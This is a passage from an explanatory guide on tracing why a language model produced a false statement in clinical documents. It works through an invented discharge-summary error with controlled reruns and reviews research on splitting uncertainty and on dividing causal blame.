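The investigator can next add a marking rule to the prompt, such as one point for a right answer, minus three for an error and zero for "I don't know". If the model now abstains, it had some usable signal of its own uncertainty, and its default habit of answering contributed to the error. If it still gives the false answer, the investigator can add a document that contradicts that answer. If the model then changes its answer, its confidence was fragile, although *Unanimously Wrong* found that most unanimous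 errors persist when the model is shown such a document.

The investigator should test the same abstention rule on similar questions that the model normally answers correctly. If the model abstains on those too, the rule has only made it more cautious in general. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is a weaker check. This percentage is informative only after the investigator has compared the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on many questions from the same specialty.

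## Working out which cause produced a given error

An investigator usually starts with one false sentence and several possible causes. They can narrow down the causes by rerunning the prompt that produced the sentence, changing one thing at a time, and counting how often the error returns.

### A drug the patient never took

In this invented case, a 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. A language model drafts her discharge summary from the notes, and the draft lists bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. The patient, her family doctor and her pharmacist confirm that she has never taken it. The investigator searches the prompt and finds one mention of the drug, in the admission note, where a clerk entered it by mistake.

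Before the reruns, the investigator saves the complete prompt, records the model version and settings, and decides what will count as the error. In this case, an error is any summary that lists bisoprolol, under that name or a brand name, as a drug the patient takes or took. Each run uses a new conversation and the product's normal randomness. If the software always picked the most likely token, 20 runs would be nearly identical, and the count would show little about how often the error occurs.

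| Version of the prompt | Summaries listing bisoprolol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Unrelated line removed | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| Bisoprolol entry removed | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| Request reworded | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| Correct fact added, false entry left in | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |
| "Not stated" permitted | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. Each covers the long-run error rates that fit the count reasonably well. They apply only to this prompt and this model, not to other patients.

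Removing the false entry cut the error rate by 80 percentage points (95% interval 52 to 90), so the record was the main source of the error. Removing an unrelated line had no such effect, which shows that not just any edit removes the error. Rewording the request also made no clear difference.

Permission to write "not stated" should not help much here, because the record names a drug. The drop from 18 to 16 could easily be random variation. The investigator would need about 200 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%.

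The correct fact was in a pharmacist's line: "Patient has never taken bisoprolol." The false entry, which contradicted this line, was still in the prompt, and the model followed it in 6 of 20 summaries. How the model handled the conflict therefore also contributed to these errors.

The two errors that remained after the entry was removed may have been guesses, since doctors often prescribe bisoprolol for atrial fibrillation. The investigator can test this by removing the entry and allowing the answer "not stated" in the same prompt. A result of 0 errors in 20 would fit this explanation but would not confirm it, because the difference between 0 and 2 in 20 could be due to chance.

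*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Its software corrects selected false claims, keeps everything else word for word and reruns the task. The claims count as the root cause only if the final result changes from wrong to right. One such change is weak evidence when outputs vary between runs. In the invented case, two of the 20 unedited runs also left bisoprolol out.

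### The same error from other causes

Removing a line can stop an error even when the line is true. Suppose the only mention of bisoprolol had been "Husband takes bisoprolol". Removing that line might also reduce the error count from 18 to 2, although the record contains no mistake. The investigator therefore has to check whether the line is true before blaming the record.

Adding the correct fact to the notes helps to identify a misreading. Suppose the investigator keeps the line about the husband and adds "The patient has never taken bisoprolol". If 15 of 20 summaries (53–89%) still list the drug, the model is probably misreading the notes, because nothing in them supports the error.

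An error that persists after a model is given the correct fact can also come from faulty reasoning. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) used a second model to identify the knowledge that a model seemed to lack, then supplied a web passage about it. On physics questions that had produced conflicting answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, but Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. The researchers examined 40 physics and chemistry questions by hand and found that 23 were still answered wrongly with the passage supplied. The usual reasons were lapses in logic and mistakes in long calculations, such as confusing an amount of a substance with its concentration.

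An error may be a guess if it becomes less common when the model is allowed to write "not stated". Suppose the notes mention atrial fibrillation but no drug for it, the hospital's template contains the line "Heart rate drug:", and the model writes "bisoprolol" there in 18 of 20 summaries. If allowing it to write "not stated" reduces this to 3 of 20 (95% confidence interval 5–36%), the model was probably guessing to fill a line it could have left blank.

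If the notes never mention bisoprolol and changing the prompt doesn't affect the error, a pattern learned in fine-tuning becomes a more likely cause. The investigator can then submit invented records of patients who have no heart disease. If the model still lists bisoprolol, it is not inferring the drug from a heart disease diagnosis.

### Questions answered from memory

When a clinician asks a general question without supplying a record, there is no line to remove, so the main evidence is how much the answers vary when the question is repeated. Suppose the question is how often to give a rarely used drug, and the correct answer is once a week. In 20 runs, the model answers "every 12 hours" seven times, "every 8 hours" six times, "once a day" five times and "every 6 hours" twice. Such scattered answers suggest a gap in the model's knowledge. If it instead answers "once a day" in 19 of the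 20 runs, it more likely learned a falsehood.

Researchers use different thresholds to separate these patterns. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) classes a model as consistently incorrect if it gives the same wrong answer in at least half of the runs, and has a separate category for cases where the model gives more than ten distinct answers. It also describes cases where the right answer appears in a small fraction of the runs, which suggests that the model has some knowledge of it.

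Studies also use "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for errors that recur under every wording, while the semantic entropy paper uses it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run. An investigator comparing studies has to check which meaning applies.

A model that gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly may still have stored the correct fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and concluded that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Many errors that looked like missing knowledge were failures to recall a stored fact, especially a rarely mentioned one. The models recalled some of these facts when allowed to reason before answering. The benchmark tests general knowledge, so the share of facts stored could be lower for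 obscure medical facts.

The investigator can ask the question again several times with reasoning turned on. If most answers are right, the model probably had the fact and failed to retrieve it. The test has to be run on the model that made the original error, because different models hallucinate on different questions, as Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*.

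### An attempt to divide blame between prompt and model

Anh-Hoang and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's hallucination comes from its prompts. They tested five openly available models on 100 examples from each of several general test collections, using five styles of prompt, including a plain question, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a vague or misleading request. They then scored each model on prompt sensitivity (how much its hallucination rate varies between prompts) and model variability (how much rates vary between models given the same prompt).

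The researchers used the median scores, 7.9 and 5.7 percentage points, as cut-offs. They labelled a model "prompt-dominant" if only its prompt sensitivity was high, "model-dominant" if only its model variability was high, and "mixed" if both were high.

| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 9.1 | 4.5 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | Mixed |
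| Gwen | 7.9 | 5.7 | Mixed |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 5.3 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 6.0 | 8.0 | Model-dominant |

If this reading is right, better prompts would help LLaMA 2 most, while DeepSeek would need better training or retrieval. Across the models, 38.3% of answers to vague prompts contained hallucinations, compared with 18.1% of answers to step-by-step prompts.

There are reasons to doubt the labels. Mistral is below both cut-offs, so it should be "unclassified" under the paper's own rule. The paper defines model variability as how a single prompt affects several models, yet it gives each model its own score without explaining how. It also contradicts itself on the effect of prompts, because the caption of another figure describes the influence of prompt style on hallucination as weak. The paper reports hallucination rates for GPT-4 but lists GPT-4 among the models it did not evaluate.

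Models can also share an error because they learned the same myth, but the method treats a shared error as a sign of a bad prompt. LLaMA 2 answered that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, and the paper classifies this error as prompt-induced, although the question was clear and the myth is common. One of the paper's "vague" prompts includes the phrase "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva", so the test also mixes vagueness with false premises.

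Anh-Hoang and colleagues also propose a joint score, which should be positive when a prompt and a model together produce more hallucination than their separate effects would predict. But the formula reduces to an average of squared interactions over a complete table of prompts and models, so it cannot be negative. A positive score therefore means that prompt and model interact, but the combination could either raise or lower the error rate.

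The scores measure a model's average behaviour, not the cause of any one error. The study's basic design is still useful for a clinical investigation, because running several versions of one prompt on several models shows whether the error depends on the prompt, the model or a particular combination of the two.

### Separating uncertainty in the question from uncertainty in the model

A model may give conflicting answers because the question is unclear or because the model does not know the answer. Semantic entropy measures the total spread without separating these reasons. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate them by adding different clarifications to the question and comparing the answers:

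total uncertainty = disagreement between clarified versions + average uncertainty within each version

In the apixaban question, for example, the correct dose for the 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg is 5 mg if his creatinine is 1.0 and 2.5 mg if it is 1.7. The invented results below are for three models that each answer "5 mg" half the time and "2.5 mg" half the time, averaged over the two clarifications.

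| "5 mg" when creatinine is 1.0 | "5 mg" when creatinine is 1.7 | Total | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The model in the top row needs only the creatinine result to apply the dosing rule, whereas the model in the bottom row doesn't apply the rule even when it has the result. Their total uncertainty is the same, so only the way that uncertainty is split shows which model a clarifying question would help. The method cannot detect an error that a model makes consistently, because a model that always answered "5 mg" would score 0 in every column despite being wrong for half of these patients.

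Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 general questions, some of them ambiguous. Disagreement between the answers to clarified versions of each question identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.90 when the clarifications came from the test collection instead of a model. The method therefore depends heavily on having the right clarifications.

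They suggested that the uncertainty left within each version could estimate the model's ignorance, while noting that this departs from the usual definition. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) show that this remaining uncertainty can be above zero even for a model with perfect knowledge. For example, nobody can be certain whether a given patient's blood clot will return, however complete the question. They divide uncertainty into three parts and match each with an action. If clarification would remove the uncertainty, the action is to ask the user. If a better model would remove it, the action is to improve the model. If it is randomness that neither would remove, the action is to abstain.

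On 1,971 general questions, the measure of missing information detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the models used. The other two measures scored between 0.44 and 0.55, close to chance. This difference is in the expected direction but too small to identify the cause of a single error.

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) vary the wording, the model and the random choice of tokens one at a time. On general knowledge questions, variation across paraphrases predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama 3 8B and 0.76 for Gemma 3 27B. Disagreement between five fine-tuned copies of each model, which was supposed to reveal gaps in knowledge, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Variation across paraphrases, which Taparia and colleagues call "input ambiguity", mainly measures sensitivity to wording, because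 a paraphrase of an incomplete question is usually just as incomplete. Even when wording and random choice both caused little variation, 17% of the answers were wrong.

Nan and colleagues leave the question unchanged and have a second model read ten answers to it, then judge whether they differ because the question is ambiguous, because the first model lacks knowledge, or both. For instance, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model answered Robert Borden in some cases and Arthur Meighen in others, and mentioned that Meighen took over in July. These answers reflect two readings of "in 1920", so they differ because the question is ambiguous.

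Clarifying a question should help most when the question is ambiguous. On one collection of questions, clarification reduced Llama 3 8B's uncertainty by 37% for those labelled ambiguous and by 24% for those labelled as knowledge gaps. The difference is in the expected direction, but the 24% reduction for supposedly clear questions means that the labels overlap or that clarification also helps a model recall facts.

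In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model such as GPT-4o rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart using a model's internal activity before it answered. Across four models, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. Replacing the flagged questions with their clear originals raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

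The near-perfect scores may partly reflect the style of the rewritten questions, and real patients would not always supply the missing details so clearly. Liu and colleagues also note that the classifier cannot detect a clear question built on false information, and that it needs access to the model's internals. The classifier would therefore have missed the false bisoprolol entry, and an outside investigator could not use it on most commercial products.

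### Why shares of blame need not add to 100%

Epidemiologists have long faced the same difficulty in dividing responsibility for a disease among its causes. They use the attributable fraction, which Levine (2006) explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*. Applied to a model's errors, it is:

attributable fraction = (original error rate − error rate without the cause) ÷ original error rate

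In the version of the invented case with the template line "Heart rate drug:", permission to write "not stated" reduced the errors from 18 to 3, preventing 15 of the 18, or 83%. Suppose that deleting the template line instead reduces them to 2, preventing 89%. The two percentages add up to 172% because most of the errors needed both the template line and the lack of permission to leave it blank. Either change prevents these errors, so they count toward both percentages.

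In Kenneth Rothman's model of causation, which *Educational note* summarises, a disease occurs when a set of component causes is complete, and different sets can cause the same disease. The set that causes a younger woman's heart attack might include smoking and oral contraceptives. In the same way, a false entry and a language model that accepts it can together produce a false summary.

Fractions can also add up to less than 100%. If two notes contain the same false entry, deleting either entry may change nothing, because the model copies the other. Each entry then has a fraction of 0%, although deleting both would stop the error. If single changes have no effect, an investigator should therefore try them in pairs.

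Levine adds that the fraction of errors attributed to a cause depends on how someone removes that cause. In the bisoprolol case, deleting the false entry cut the errors from 18 to 2, or by 89%. Counteracting the same entry with a pharmacist's correction cut them from 18 to 6, or by 67%. Reporting what was changed and the two error counts is clearer than writing that the record was "89% responsible".

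Labels for types of error also overlap. GPT-4o used three labels to classify the wrong answers that Liao and colleagues collected. The shares for these labels add up to 185.4% because GPT-4o classified 98.0% of the answers as factual errors and most of those also as incomplete reasoning. The labels describe what is wrong with an answer, so they don't identify which change would have prevented the error.

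### What remains unknown without the training data

The bisoprolol error could be traced without knowing anything about the model's training, because the cause was in the prompt. When a model answers from memory, rerunning the prompt can suggest whether an error came from a gap in the model's knowledge or a falsehood it learned, but this leaves several questions open.

- **Whether the fact was in the training text.** A model may fail to recall a fact that it saw many times, and a correct answer after reasoning may be an inference rather than a memory.
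- **Where a repeated falsehood came from.** A match with an old guideline is only circumstantial evidence. The same claim may have reached the model through later documents, fine-tuning examples or the preferences of people who rated its answers.
- **Whether removing the text would remove the error.** Even a developer who finds the false document would have to retrain the model without it to be sure.

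Experts cannot determine the cause of an error from a model's answer alone. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, two physicians sorted models' diagnostic errors into five types, including knowledge deficiency and misinterpretation of key clues. A physician can see that an answer ignored a clue, but not whether the model lacked the knowledge to use it.

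### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedy depends on the results of the reruns. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) makes a similar distinction for patients' questions. Retrieval supplies information the model lacks, rewriting helps when the question is badly worded, and only asking the patient can supply details the patient has not mentioned. In its tests, obtaining the missing context worked far better than improving the wording.

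| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Removing a false entry stops the error | Correct the record, including copied notes, and have the tool flag entries that conflict |
| The error survives although the prompt contains the correct fact | Give the model a shorter extract or use one that reads more reliably, and show the source passage beside each drug |
| Clarifying the question stops the error | Ask for the missing fact, or give a separate answer for each possibility |
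| Permission to write "not stated" stops the error | Allow blanks in the template and stop penalising them in tests |
| Answers from memory are scattered | Add retrieval from a reliable source |
| The same wrong answer recurs from memory | Put the current guidance in the prompt and report the error to the developer |
| Only the fine-tuned version makes the error | Remove unsupported statements from the training examples and retrain |

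A general warning to be careful is a weaker choice than any of these, since it can also make a model reject true details.

The investigator should test the chosen remedy on other records before relying on it. For the bisoprolol error, these should include records of patients who do take the drug. A tool that never lists bisoprolol would pass the original test 20 times out of 20, but would leave a needed medicine off other patients' summaries.
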